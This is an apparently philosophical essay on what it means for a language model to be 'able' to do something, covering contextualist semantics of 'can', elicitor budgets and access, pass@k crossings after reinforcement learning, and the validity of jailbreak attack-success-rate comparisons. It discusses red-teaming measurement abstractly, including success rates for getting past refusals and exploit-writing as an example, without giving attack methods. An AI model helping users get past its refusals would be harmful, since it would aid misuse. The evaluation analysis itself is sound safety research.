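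Jaster replies that every serious rival account of ability also uses proportions, so the problem doesn't count against hers in particular. She also appeals to measure theory, the part of mathematics that assigns sizes to infinite sets. There are infinitely many numbers both between 0 and 1 and between 0 and 0.3, but the second interval is still 30% as long as the first. If we could say how similar possible situations are to one another, we could treat similarity as distance and compare the sizes of regions. Jaster admits that finding the right measure of similarity is hard, and suggests using probabilities if proportions turn out to make no sense. Vetter's reply, in Iwata's summary, is to count over a finite set of situations chosen to be as varied as possible.

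A language model has a finite number of possible prompts of any given length, so infinity is hardly a problem. If the model uses 65,536 different tokens, there are 65,536^10, or about 10^48, possible ten-token prompts. It is harder to decide how much each prompt should count. Suppose a model does X whenever a prompt begins with the single token "Please", and never otherwise. If every ten-token prompt counts equally, X is reachable from one prompt in 65,536, or about 0.0015%. If prompts count according to how often people type them, and a fifth of users begin with "Please", the figure is 20%, about 13,000 times as high.

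Both figures are valid. Counting every string equally gives most of the weight to gibberish, but an automated search that tries random strings would produce prompts in roughly those proportions. Measure theory can be used to compute a proportion only after someone has chosen a measure, which for a model means choosing a distribution of prompts. An evaluator could get a single scale by using one standard distribution for all models. The score would then depend partly on that convention and partly on the model, unlike a person's height, which is the same whoever measures it.

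### Whether a success rate measures fallibility

Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, accepts that the abilities a person has on a particular occasion come in degrees, but denies that a success rate measures them. In one example, J. L. Austin, the philosopher who gave the example of the missed putt, plays golf with Bennett, a professional. Both are able to hole a certain short putt, but Austin's ability is more *fallible*, meaning more liable to fail. Storrs-Fox argues against the view, which includes Jaster's, that an ability's fallibility is the proportion of failures among the realistic situations in which the person tries, or intends, to do the thing.

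His counterexample is Emma, who likes red sweets and always gets one if she tries. Occasionally, though, a lapse in her brain's processing distracts her before she tries. If the chance of such a lapse is 3%, her ability to take a sweet should be slightly fallible, but she never fails when she tries, so her score is perfect. The answer that works for a phobia is that there are no realistic situations in which the person tries. Applied to Emma, that answer would make her wholly unable to take a sweet, which is also wrong.

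One might combine the success rate with a measure of how reliably Emma forms the intention. Jaster tentatively suggests measuring the ability to intend by how often people form an intention when they have an overriding reason to. Storrs-Fox replies that someone with every reason to eat his spinach may decline because he dislikes it, even though he is no less able to intend to eat it. Someone else may form an intention easily on an ordinary day but fail to form it when the stakes are high, so Jaster's measure would understate his ability.

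Storrs-Fox's own measure is based on how easily a successful action could have failed. The *fragility* of the action is the proportion of failures among the possible situations close to the success, excluding those in which the person deliberately doesn't do the thing. If Bennett holes the putt in 90 of 100 close situations, misses by accident in two, and misses on purpose in eight to cheer Austin up, the fragility of her putt is 2/92, or about 2%. The fallibility of an ability is the fragility of its least fragile realistic exercise.

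Storrs-Fox takes the least fragile exercise partly because learning a worse method shouldn't make anyone less able. Suppose Austin holes 90% of ordinary shots and then learns a trick shot that works 10% of the time. If half the relevant situations now involve the trick shot, his success rate falls to 50%. On Storrs-Fox's measure, Austin's ability stays the same because it still depends on his ordinary shot.

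He also wants to keep the standard theory in linguistics, on which "I can hit that pigeon" is true if there is some relevant possible situation in which I hit it. To explain why the sentence seems false when the pigeon is on a distant roof, he holds that a sufficiently lucky hit doesn't count as a hit for the purposes of the conversation. His account still has a vague, context-dependent cut-off, but it now applies to single actions.

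Storrs-Fox seems right about Emma, and the point is serious for models. The tuned model that attempts hate speech on one request in ten thousand is an extreme version of her case. A success rate among attempts leaves out both her lapses and the model's refusals.

But his own measure doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the close situations are a million requests to that model, which attempts 100, succeeds at 95 of those, and refuses the other 999,900. Its fallibility then depends on whether a refusal is more like Bennett's deliberate miss or Emma's lapse. If refusals are deliberate, they are excluded, and the fallibility is 5/100, or 5%. If they aren't, they count as failures, and it is over 99.99%. An evaluator can't choose between these using only a thin, behavioural idea of "trying". Someone worried about misuse can avoid the question by counting all refusals as failures, since even a deliberate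 refusal denies the user what he asked for.

Scoring a model by its least fragile exercise also raises the problem of the strange string again. If typing the string counts as a realistic situation, the model's best performance is hardly fragile, so the model scores as highly able. Storrs-Fox doesn't settle a similar case, in which someone can easily type 83463 but doesn't know that it opens a particular safe. He says that "I am nearly infallibly able to open the safe" seems true on one reading and false on another. So his dispute with Jaster doesn't undermine the idea of a scale with a cut-off, but the two measures can give the same model very different scores.

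### One basis or one number

Part of the appeal of a single scale may come from confusing two senses in which something could "ground" claims about what a model can do. It could mean that all these claims depend on the model's weights, the numbers set during training. It could also mean that one number is enough to work out whether each claim is true. Every claim can depend on the weights even if no single number computed from them is enough to decide all the claims.

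The claim about a basis is plausible, but some abilities also depend on an agent's surroundings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin calls abilities *narrow* if they depend only on an agent's internal constitution, so that two exact internal duplicates under the same laws of nature share them all. Two copies of a model with the same weights and architecture are such duplicates. *Wide* abilities also depend on the surroundings. One of Jaster's examples is the ability to impress John, which depends a good deal on John. A model's ability to book a flight depends on both its weights and its *harness*, the software around it that manages its prompts, memory and tools.

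Even for narrow abilities, yes-or-no claims can share one basis without a single score being able to settle them all. For example, a rigid box measuring 10 by 10 by 100 cm passes through a square hole 15 cm across, but a rigid cube measuring 20 cm each way doesn't. The cube fits in a locker measuring 50 cm each way, but the long box doesn't, even diagonally. The shapes of the boxes settle every such question, but no single score with a movable cut-off can give both answers, because the long box would have to score higher than the cube for the hole and lower for the locker. This rules out even an objective measure that depends only on shape, such as volume.

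## What context adds to "can" besides a cut-off

The questions about the two boxes differ in wording, since one mentions a hole and the other a locker. With "can", people often ask different questions in exactly the same words. On the standard account of how they do this, from David Lewis (1976) and Angelika Kratzer (1977), "S can do X" is true in a conversation if S's doing X is compatible with the facts its speakers take as given, called the *facts held fixed*.

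The course notes *Contextualism and Ability* give a version of Lewis's example about speaking Finnish, in which David has no experience of Finnish and no gift for languages. When people compare him with other animals, they hold fixed facts about the human larynx and nervous system. Speaking Finnish is compatible with those facts, so "David can speak Finnish" is true. When they compare him with a native speaker, they also hold fixed his lack of experience, and the same sentence is false.

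In another example, Tim has travelled back in time to kill his grandfather. He has the skill, an excellent rifle and perfect weather, but Grandfather died in bed in 1957. Tim can kill Grandfather if we hold fixed only his skill, equipment and opportunity, but not if we also hold fixed how Grandfather died. These claims don't contradict each other, just as a traveller who says "I packed everything" doesn't contradict a friend who points out that the traveller's furniture is still at home.

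Philosophers usually state the account in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Let F(C) be the set of facts held fixed in context C. Then "S can do X" is true in C if and only if there is a possible world in which all the facts in F(C) hold and S does X. In symbols,

can(S, X) is true in C ⇔ ∃w [w ∈ ⋂F(C) and S does X in w],

where ⋂F(C) is the set of worlds in which every fact in F(C) holds. Adding a fact to F(C) can only shrink this set, so it can turn a "can" into a "can't" but never the reverse.

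If speakers hold enough facts fixed, "can" becomes useless. A fatalist argues that if I won't in fact write a book this summer, I can't write one. On Lewis's account, this is true only if we hold fixed that I won't write it, which is what we wanted to leave open. A developer who says that users can't get a model to write malware may be making the same mistake, by holding fixed that nobody will ever find a prompt that works. The claim is then true in the same sense as "Tim can't kill Grandfather", and it doesn't help us assess the risk.

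The account suits language models in one respect, because it doesn't require S to try or intend anything. Kratzer's example "Hydrangeas can grow here" may be true of a place that has none, as long as the soil and climate allow it.

Kratzer later added a ranking of worlds by how well they satisfy the norms or goals that matter in the conversation. A parent who says "I can't come to the party" means that she doesn't come in any of the best worlds compatible with the facts. There may still be worse worlds in which she abandons her children for the evening and comes. "The assistant can't discuss doses of medicine" is similarly ambiguous. It may mean that the model fails when it tries, or only that the company has a rule against it.

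### Moving a cut-off and changing the facts

*Ability and Possibility* (Schwarz 2020) gives an example in which context sets both which facts we hold fixed and how well someone must perform. Charley is a skilled pianist on an Arctic expedition with no piano. "Charley can play the piano" is true if we care about his training and false if we want him to play tonight. If he has broken his arm, we may or may not hold that fixed. Even if he has never had a lesson, the sentence may still be true if we are asking which instruments he could learn. Anyone can make a noise by pressing the keys, but by "play" we usually mean something better than that.

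Raising the standard of playing moves the cut-off but never reorders people on the scale, whereas changing which facts are held fixed can. If Charley scores higher than Dora with certain facts held fixed, no cut-off makes "can" true of Dora and false of Charley.

Changing the facts can do that. Suppose Dora has never had a lesson but is sitting at a piano next to a patient teacher. People planning a concert for next year hold fixed what Dora and Charley have learned and ignore where they are, so they may truly say that Charley can play "Chopsticks" and Dora can't. People who want to hear "Chopsticks" within the hour hold fixed where the two are but allow for a quick lesson, so they may truly say that Dora can play it and Charley can't.

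Schwarz argues that "can" has more than one "general" reading to set beside the specific one. The facts held fixed may or may not include each of the broken arm, the missing lessons and the missing piano, and he describes the range of possible meanings as almost open-ended. If he is right, a defender of the single scale would need more than two scales, one for general ability and one for specific ability. Giving each meaning its own scale would amount to accepting his account of context.

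The two kinds of context-dependence fit together in one formula. Let s(M, X; F) be the probability that model M does X given the facts F, and let t be the degree cut-off. Then

"M can do X" is true in C ⇔ s(M, X; F(C)) ≥ t(C).

Lewis and Kratzer require only one suitable world, which roughly means a probability above zero. An evaluator who requires more has to choose t as well as F. Mandelkern and colleagues' account of general ability has the same two parts. On their account, someone has a general ability if they have the matching specific ability in a suitable proportion of normal circumstances, where both the suitable proportion and the normal circumstances depend on context.

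### What evaluators hold fixed

For a language model, the facts held fixed include many outside the model, like Charley's missing piano. They include what the people trying to get the model to do X know and can do (the elicitor population), how long they can keep trying (the budget), and whether they can only type into a chat window or can also see the model's probabilities, attach tools or train it further (access). When the concern is harm, a threat model should specify all of these. It should also define what counts as doing X, because the output has to be good enough for the next step in the attack.

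Machine-learning researchers sometimes write such facts into their definitions. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) studies models that handle both images and text, and breaks tasks into steps that depend on earlier steps. It defines capability on a step X as

Cap(X; a) = P(X succeeds | do(prerequisites = a)),

where "do" means that the experimenters set the prerequisites themselves. They can leave the model to work out the earlier steps, supply the right answers to those steps, or supply wrong ones. The same model therefore has three capability figures for the same step. A model that reads a chart badly but reasons well from correct readings might look weak on the first figure and strong on the second.

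The definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis* likewise has a place for facts, in its distributions of questions and prompts, as well as a cut-off. But when a developer shortens a result to "the model can do X", readers lose both. A *relativized ability claim* puts them back. It can follow this template:

With access A and budget B, an elicitor drawn from population E gets model M to do X with probability at least t.

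Take an invented model whose weights anyone can download, and let X be writing a working program to exploit a given published flaw in a web server. Here are two ways of filling in the template:

- With the model's weights, a month and $10,000 of computing, a professional security tester gets the model to do X with probability at least 50%.
- With only a public chat window and one evening, an adult who has never programmed gets the model to do X with probability at least 50%.

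If the real probabilities are 80% and 2%, the first claim is true and the second is false, even though the model, the task and the cut-off are the same. A tester who says "it can" and a teacher who says "it can't" may each be correctly reporting one of these results.

The ranking of two models can also reverse, as it did for Charley and Dora. Suppose one model's ability is locked behind a long password, while another has no password but shows the ability only after weeks of patient prompting. Someone with the password and one free afternoon can use the ability in the first model but not the second. An outsider with several months but no password can use it only in the second. A claim that one model is "more able" therefore has to specify for whom.

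### Success by accident

On Lewis and Kratzer's formula, ordinary users can reach a strange string even if we hold fixed that they don't know it, though it seems natural to say that their ignorance means they can't. Schwarz explains why with Maisy, who is standing in front of a safe and doesn't know that the combination is 448-961-5237. She is capable of dialling those digits, so even with her ignorance held fixed, there are worlds in which she dials them by luck and opens the safe. The formula therefore implies that she can open it, and by the same reasoning, it implies that any user can type the string.

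The problem is worse for UNIFORM, the imaginary program that picks each token at random whatever the prompt. With 65,536 tokens to choose from, its chance of producing one particular 300-token program is

(1/65,536)^300 = 2^(−4,800) ≈ 10^(−1,445).

This isn't zero, so the formula implies that UNIFORM can write the program and prove any theorem with a proof of that length.

Schwarz replies that "can" has two readings. Maisy can open the safe *effectively*, because she can do something that in fact amounts to opening it, but she can't open it *transparently*. To do something transparently, a person must act on a decision that by itself justifies her in believing she'll succeed, provided that success is within her control at all. The proviso allows for cases like Dotty's, who wrongly believes that the only door in the room is locked. Dotty can open the door transparently, since she would know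 what to do if someone told her it was possible. If there were three doors, and trying a wrong one locked them all, she would need luck, and Schwarz thinks she could no longer leave in the transparent sense.

For a language model, the decision and the belief must be the user's. A user who knows that repeating a prompt helps Flash-Lite can transparently get the twenty-fifth name from it, while a user who doesn't know this can get the name only effectively. Nobody can transparently get a proof from UNIFORM, because no prompt gives anyone a reason to expect one.

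But this doesn't quite explain what is wrong with UNIFORM. Schwarz accepts that a hopeless darts player can hit the bull's-eye, even transparently, if a time-traveller has told her that her next throw will hit. Suppose the time-traveller tells a user that UNIFORM's output tomorrow at noon will be a working program. The user can then get the program transparently, but UNIFORM is no better at programming than before. Schwarz's condition is about what the person knows, so it works for claims about users but isn't enough on its own for claims about models.

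Santorio, in *Ability as Dependence Modality*, offers a condition that may help. He thinks "S is able to do X" requires that whether S does X depends on S, not on luck or outside circumstances. In one of his examples, Ben is a mediocre darts player whose friend Camille, a magician, will use a spell to steer his dart into the target. Ben is certain to hit, but it doesn't sound true that he is able to. Santorio also argues that the subject needn't be an agent, since we can say that an algorithm is able to approximate the solutions of some equations. If we treat UNIFORM's random draws as outside circumstances, then whether it produces a working program doesn't depend on UNIFORM, just as whether the dart hits doesn't depend on Ben. The condition also excludes cases where a user writes the whole exploit into the prompt and asks the model to copy it out.

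### Finding something that would work

Mandelkern and colleagues think that ability requires more than compatibility with the facts. In their example, Susie, a small child who has never got a dart to stick in the board, says "I can hit the bullseye on this throw." Her hitting it is compatible with the facts, but that doesn't make her able to do it.

They object to excluding lucky hits by considering only normal worlds, because people are often able to do very abnormal things. Susie, a small child who speaks English, is able to say "The world is everything that is the case", the opening of a difficult work of philosophy, though her saying it would be at least as odd as her hitting the bull's-eye. Evaluators face the same problem if they count only normal prompts. A model that would write a tax form in rhyming couplets on request is able to do so, even though hardly anyone asks for one.

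They therefore require an available action that would succeed if the person tried it. For models, we can apply this to the elicitor:

there is some action a, available to the elicitor, such that if she tried a, M would do X.

Another of their examples separates skill from knowledge. Smith is an expert darts player, but he doesn't know that today's darts are slightly heavy. An onlooker can truly say that Smith is able to hit the bull's-eye and just has to allow for the extra weight. The same remark about Susie doesn't sound true, because nothing she tried would reliably hit the bull's-eye. Flash-Lite is like Smith because it can find the twenty-fifth name, and the user just has to send the prompt twice. With UNIFORM, there is no similarly simple step the user could take.

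Kendrick (2025), in *Ability Modals and Homogeneity*, objects that this account assumes a definite answer to what would happen if someone tried. Suppose John is about to draw from a shuffled pack. On the account, he would draw either a red card or some other card, so he is either able to draw a red card or able to draw a card that isn't red. Yet he seems to have neither ability, because the draw is up to chance. Mandelkern and colleagues can say that it's indeterminate which ability he has. Kendrick thinks this doesn't go far enough, because it still makes it a sort of logical truth that he has one of them.

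Language models are usually like the shuffled pack. If a prompt produces working code three times in ten, there may be no definite answer to whether it would have worked had someone sent it at noon. The template avoids this problem by replacing "would" with a probability, but someone then has to choose t.

### One success and endless failure

Evaluators often have a transcript in which a model did a task once. Whether this shows that the model can do the task depends on the principle that if S does X, then S can do X, which Boylan calls Success in *Does Success Entail Ability?*. He is concerned with specific abilities, such as hitting the bull's-eye on the next throw.

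There are good reasons to accept Success. If a terrible player has just hit the bull's-eye, we have to admit that he was able to hit it on that throw. It also sounds absurd to say "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will." So "can't" seems to entail "won't", which is equivalent to Success in classical logic. Lewis and Kratzer's account implies both, because the facts it holds fixed are true, so the actual world is always compatible with them.

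Boylan nevertheless rejects Success. He imagines a darts player who never misses the board but often hits the bottom half when he aims for the top, and the top when he aims for the bottom. The player knows he'll hit one half or the other. If Success were valid, it would follow that on this throw he can hit the top or he can hit the bottom, and neither seems true. If we divide the board into a million numbered regions, Success even implies that there is a particular region he can hit on this throw, which isn't credible. Similarly, a model that guesses at multiple-choice questions will get some of them right, but we wouldn't say beforehand that it could answer those.

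His solution is that a claim about ability can be neither true nor false while the outcome is open. "I can do X" is true if some available action would settle that I do X. Before the throw, nothing the player can do settles which half he'll hit, so it's indeterminate whether he can hit the top. After he hits it, the outcome is settled, and it's true that he was able to. Kendrick explains the past tense differently, by noting that "was able to" often means much the same as "managed to". "The model was able to write the exploit" may therefore describe only a single event, not what the model can do in general.

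Kendrick points out that saying someone "can" do something takes more than a fluke, while saying they "can't" rules out even a fluke. If Bob hits the bull's-eye one time in ten, many speakers are unwilling to say either that he is able to hit it or that he is unable to, though one of Kendrick's reviewers was happy with "able". A single cut-off leaves no room for such cases. If the cut-off t is 50%, an evaluator has to say that a model that succeeds in 30% of trials can't do the task, even though it quite possibly will. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* fits ordinary usage better because it has two cut-offs, one for statistical impossibility and a higher one for reliable success. An evaluator with only one cut-off should write "falls short of 50%" instead of "can't".

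This also explains why a single transcript is so effective against a developer who has said that a model can't do something. One success refutes "can't" if the developer meant the word in the ordinary way and the claim covered the person who got the transcript. It doesn't show that the model can do the thing reliably, or that other people could get it to.

Kadri Vihvelin (1996) argues that a person can't do a thing if all her attempts at it would fail, however hard and often she tried. Her example is Suzy, a time-traveller who goes back to kill herself as a baby. Suzy is a competent shot at close range, but her gun jams, she misses, or something else stops her every time, because the baby has to grow up to be Suzy. Lewis would say that by ordinary standards Suzy can kill the baby, but Vihvelin says that she can't by any standard that matters when we decide what to do.

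A contextualist can accept Vihvelin's principle and still resist her conclusion, because whether all of Suzy's attempts would fail also depends on context. If we hold fixed that the baby survives, Suzy would always fail, so she can't kill the baby. If we hold fixed only her aim and her gun, some of her shots would hit. Vihvelin won't accept that the second is an ordinary way of thinking about Suzy's attempts. She has a point, because someone who asks what would happen if Suzy fired usually keeps in mind who Suzy is.

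Whichever side of that argument is right, the principle is of limited use to evaluators because it applies only to people who would fail however long they tried. An outsider trying passwords at random would eventually get into the locked model, though it might take a million years, so the principle doesn't imply that she can't. The useful claim is that she can't do it within her budget. Even if she would fail forever, the principle would imply only that she can't get the model to do X, and a colleague with the password could still do so quickly.

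### Two evaluators who seem to disagree

Suppose the tester and the teacher from the two template claims meet. She says, "The model can write exploits", and he says, "No, it can't." If each speaks relative to their own context, both may be right, but it's hard to see what he is denying when he says "no".

The contextualist can say that the tester and the teacher now share a conversation but haven't agreed on which facts to hold fixed. The tester thinks they should be talking about professionals, and the teacher thinks they should be talking about his students. They really do disagree, but about whom to worry about, and they could go on disagreeing about that even if they both accepted the two filled-in claims.

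Retraction is harder for the contextualist to explain. Mandelkern and colleagues return to Lizzie, who has one press and doesn't know which of a hundred buttons wins the prize. Matt says that she can't win. Sally replies that Lizzie can push the first button, and the second, and so on, and that one of them is the winning button, so she can push it and win. Mandelkern and colleagues think it would be reasonable for Matt to retract his claim. But if he spoke truly in his own context, he has nothing to retract and should reply that he was right and that Sally has changed the subject.

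A relativist has a simple explanation. On this view, Matt and Sally are talking about the same claim, which is true or false only relative to the assessor's context. After Sally has spoken, Matt assesses his earlier claim from his new context, finds it false and withdraws it. The tester and the teacher also contradict each other on this view, since nobody could accept both statements from a single context.

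Relativism would make published evaluations hard to use, though. Suppose a developer writes in January that novices can't get a model to do X, and in June someone publishes a trick that any novice could copy. A January reader would judge the statement true, and a June reader who assumes novices know the trick would judge it false. On the relativist view, neither is mistaken. An auditor checking whether the developer's report was accurate needs an answer that doesn't depend on when she reads it.

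The contextualist has another way to explain Matt's retraction. Mandelkern and colleagues distinguish a *subjective* reading of "can", which depends on what the agent knows, from an *objective* one, which depends on all the relevant facts. Lizzie can win on the objective reading but not on the subjective one. Sally's argument makes the objective reading prominent, and Matt may not notice that he had the subjective one in mind. If so, his retraction is an understandable confusion of the sort that relativized claims are meant to prevent.

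Contextualism also doesn't let speakers choose whichever context suits them. In another version of the case, Lizzie is on a plane that is losing height. One of a hundred buttons turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel. The crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, and Lizzie says, "I can!" She could press the right button, but she doesn't know which one it is. The crew would be right to blame her when they found out, because their question had already fixed the relevant reading of "can". Similarly, if a regulator asks whether a model can help beginners write malware, a developer who answers "no" after testing only the model without human help has answered a different question.

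It is hard to define one strict sense of "can" that would make every other use loose talk. If "can" means that success is possible at all, UNIFORM can do nearly everything. If it means that success is compatible with all the facts, including facts about the future, nothing can do anything except what it will actually do. A sense between these would have to specify how much skill, time and access to assume, and the meaning of the word does not determine one combination. Anyone proposing such a sense would also have to explain away Charley's piano, Kratzer's hydrangeas and most other everyday uses of "can".

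A regulator could still set a strict sense of "can", for example by ruling that a model "can" do X if a team of five specialists, given its weights and three months, gets it to do X at least half the time. It would be useful for all developers to mean the same thing by the word. But this would be one relativized ability claim, with the team, access, time and success rate set by law, and a school deciding whether to give its pupils the chat window would need a different one.

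## When one number orders models correctly and when it cannot

A regulator can put every model through the same test by fixing the team, the access and the time, but a school and a security firm need answers about other people with other budgets. Whether one score per model can serve all of them depends on how the models compare as the people and budgets change. Let the success function s(M, X; e, b) be the chance that an elicitor from population e with budget b gets model M to do X. Access is part of e, since someone who can train a model further is a different kind of elicitor from someone who can only type to it. For a given model and task, the function is a table with a row for each population and a column for each budget. A reachability score r(M) replaces that table with one number.

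### The no-crossing condition

A score preserves every comparison if r(M) is greater than r(N) whenever M has a better chance of success than N under some e and b. This is possible only if no two models reverse order as e or b changes. Suppose M is more likely to succeed than N when novices have an hour, but less likely when experts have a month. Preserving both comparisons would require r(M) > r(N) and r(N) > r(M), which is impossible.

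The reverse also holds for any finite list of populations and budgets. If no two models swap places, we can give each combination on the list a positive weight and let r(M) be the weighted average of M's chances. Whatever positive weights we choose, r(M) is higher than r(N) when M is ahead of N on at least one combination and behind on none.

Ranking models in a fixed order doesn't give us a single cut-off for "can". Suppose every attempt on a model succeeds with the same probability p, whoever makes it and whatever happened before. Then p orders all such models correctly for every population and budget. But if "can" requires at least an even chance of success within the budget, p has to reach 50% for someone with one attempt, about 0.69% for someone with 100, and about 0.069% for someone with 1,000. A model with p = 1% therefore passes for the people with 100 and 1,000 attempts but fails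 for the person with one. Anyone who publishes p also has to publish a cut-off for each e and b so that readers can turn p into a yes or a no.

### Two models that swap places

Take two invented models. Model A does X with probability 0.02 on each attempt, whoever is asking. Model B does X with probability 0.5 per attempt for the 10% of people who know a certain prompt, and never for anyone else. If attempts are independent, a person drawn at random succeeds within k attempts with these probabilities:

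A: 1 − 0.98^k

B: 0.1 × (1 − 0.5^k)

| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 9.8% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.0% |

B leads for up to five attempts, and A leads from six onwards. B's figure never exceeds 10%, because 90% of people don't know the prompt, while A's keeps rising towards 100%.

The order also depends on who is using the models. Among people who know the prompt, B leads at any number of attempts, by 50% to 2% with one attempt and by almost 100% to 87% with a hundred. Among people who don't know it, A always leads. If more than 87% of people learned the prompt, then without any change to either model, B would also lead in the whole population at 100 attempts.

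However, a swap in probabilities doesn't always reverse a yes-or-no verdict, so the case for a single scale is stronger than the no-crossing condition suggests. Suppose we keep the population and the degree cut-off the same and change only the budget. Extra attempts can't lower anyone's chance of success, since nobody has to use them. So each model that ever reaches the cut-off has a smallest budget at which it does so, and "M can do X" is true at that budget and every larger one, and false at any smaller one. That smallest budget is a single score that determines whether each ability claim of this kind is true. C@τ, the computation needed to reach a success share of τ, is one such score.

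A single score stops ordering the models correctly once the degree cut-off or the population changes. With a degree cut-off of 5%, a random person needs one attempt with B and three with A. With a cut-off of 50%, the same person needs 35 attempts with A, and no number is enough with B. If the cut-off stays at 50% but the people change, someone who knows the prompt and has one attempt can get X from B but not from A, while someone who doesn't know it and has 35 attempts can get X from A but not from B. Moving a cut-off along a single scale can't reverse the verdicts on both models in this way.

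### Base models that catch up

Real models also change rank order, as the original and safety-trained versions of Qwen3-4B did on the risk-pressure curves that Ehghaghi and colleagues drew. The best-known case comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a language model attempts problems with checkable answers, a program marks the attempts, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained this way with the *base models* they started from. On problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, the trained models generally had higher pass@k when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was large.

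In one experiment, the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.2% of 821 hard mathematics problems with one attempt at each. After 450 steps of training with GRPO, a common algorithm, it solved 28.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved more than the trained one, 69.1% against 63.9%. On Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

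The explanation is similar to the one for models A and B, with problems in place of people. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems that Qwen2.5-7B almost always solves and the number that it never solved in any of its attempts. A problem that a model solves one time in ten adds little to its score when it gets one attempt, but with 128 attempts it adds almost as much as a problem the model always solves.

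Yue and colleagues write that base models consistently overtake trained ones across all benchmarks, but their tables show more mixed results. They tried six training algorithms, and on the easier benchmark, MATH500, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. On the 821 hard problems, three of the six were level with it or less than a point ahead. Longer training with GRPO did reverse the order on MATH500. The trained model's score at 256 attempts fell from 97.2% after 150 steps, above the base model's 96.2%, to 95.4% after 450. A model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning stayed above its base model at every number of attempts tested.

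Later work has challenged what the swap means. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models often reach right answers through faulty reasoning. When they counted a success only if another language model judged the reasoning correct too, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base at every k up to 1,024. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, make a similar point using a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. A base model given 8,192 attempts at each problem answered every problem correctly.

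Guessing probably doesn't explain every case where two models swap places. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it answered correctly in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found swaps in coding, where a guess will almost never pass all the tests. Still, giving the right number and solving the problem are different tasks, and two models may swap places on the first but not on the second.

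Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling score at 256 attempts does not show that training taught the model nothing new. They followed problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable, so the score fell. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight sampled attempts, the score at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

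Their own training method concentrates on problems the model hasn't yet solved. On the benchmark MATH-500, it beats the base model at every k they tested, from 75.6% against 64.5% at one attempt to 96.6% against 96.2% at 256. GRPO beats it at one attempt, with 77.5%, but falls behind from four attempts onwards.

In some comparisons, neither model overtakes the other as the number of attempts grows. On the harder mazes in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a base model that handles images and text solved nothing in up to 512 attempts, while the trained version succeeded about 10% of the time on mazes with two turns. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training may narrow the range of problems a model can solve and that prolonged training can widen it. Whether two models swap places therefore depends on the task and on how long the training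 lasts. Most of this evidence comes from small models with openly available parameters, so it's a poor guide to how often the largest commercial models swap. But if even one swap is real, no single score can preserve every comparison.

### Figures that measure different things

Two published success rates can also appear to conflict because they measure different quantities. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine *attack success rates*, the share of harmful requests for which testers get a model to comply. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability and argue that comparing two rates is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the rates measure them accurately (measurement validity). An evaluator needs a threat model to define the underlying probability, and this threat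 model specifies roughly the same things as X, e and b in the success function.

One of their examples is an earlier study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two methods of getting past a model's refusals. The first figure came from taking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the second from a single response. A method with a 1% chance of success per response would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. The study measured the two methods at very different budgets, so its figures don't show which is better at either budget.

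They also ran their own test on two small models, drawing 49 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings. The chance that a single response complied stayed at about 20% under most settings, but the chance that at least one of the 49 complied rose as the settings made the output more random. More randomness made compliance less likely for many requests but raised its probability from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. Two settings with the same single-response rate could therefore differ widely in the chance of getting at least one compliant response in 49.

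Even when two rates refer to the same probability, errors in marking can distort the comparison. Testers often use a program or another language model as a judge of whether an attempt succeeded. If the true success rate is α, the rate they will measure on average is

α × (share of real successes that the judge accepts) + (1 − α) × (share of failures that the judge wrongly accepts).

Suppose two models both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge accepts 76% of the first model's successes and 16% of its failures, so the measured rate is 46%. It accepts 90% of the second model's successes and 30% of its failures, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet the first looks clearly safer.

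Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite figures from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. The people and the budget stayed the same, so this reversal isn't a crossing in e or b. Either the judges' definitions of success differed, or at least one judge made serious errors. To show that two models really swap places, an evaluator has to rule out both possibilities first.

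### Control and availability

Philosophers have trouble ranking people's abilities for similar reasons. *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness* (Kikkert 2022) describes a surgeon who is more reliable at an operation in general, and a colleague who has a higher success rate with one type of patient. Each is more able in one sense. We could rank them by specifying which patients matter, since their order by success rate depends on the patients, just as the order of A and B depends on who knows the prompt.

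Kikkert distinguishes two kinds of reliability. A person has *local control* over an act if she would also succeed at it in all the most similar situations, and her control is greater the more the situation would have to change before she failed. An act has more *global availability* the wider the range of circumstances in which it is open to her. A learner driver may park with control on one occasion even though she couldn't park in most circumstances. Rolling below six with a fair die is an option in nearly all circumstances, but nobody who does it controls the outcome.

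Kikkert argues that control requires success in all the nearest situations, and that a high success rate in similar situations is not enough because small risks add up. Suppose a translator would get each sentence of a text right in 99% of similar situations. By the success-rate standard, she shows her ability on every sentence. But if the text has 100 sentences and her errors are independent, she would get the whole text right only about 37% of the time, too low to meet the same standard. Kikkert thinks this is the wrong result, because someone who exercises her ability on each sentence thereby exercises her ability to translate the text.

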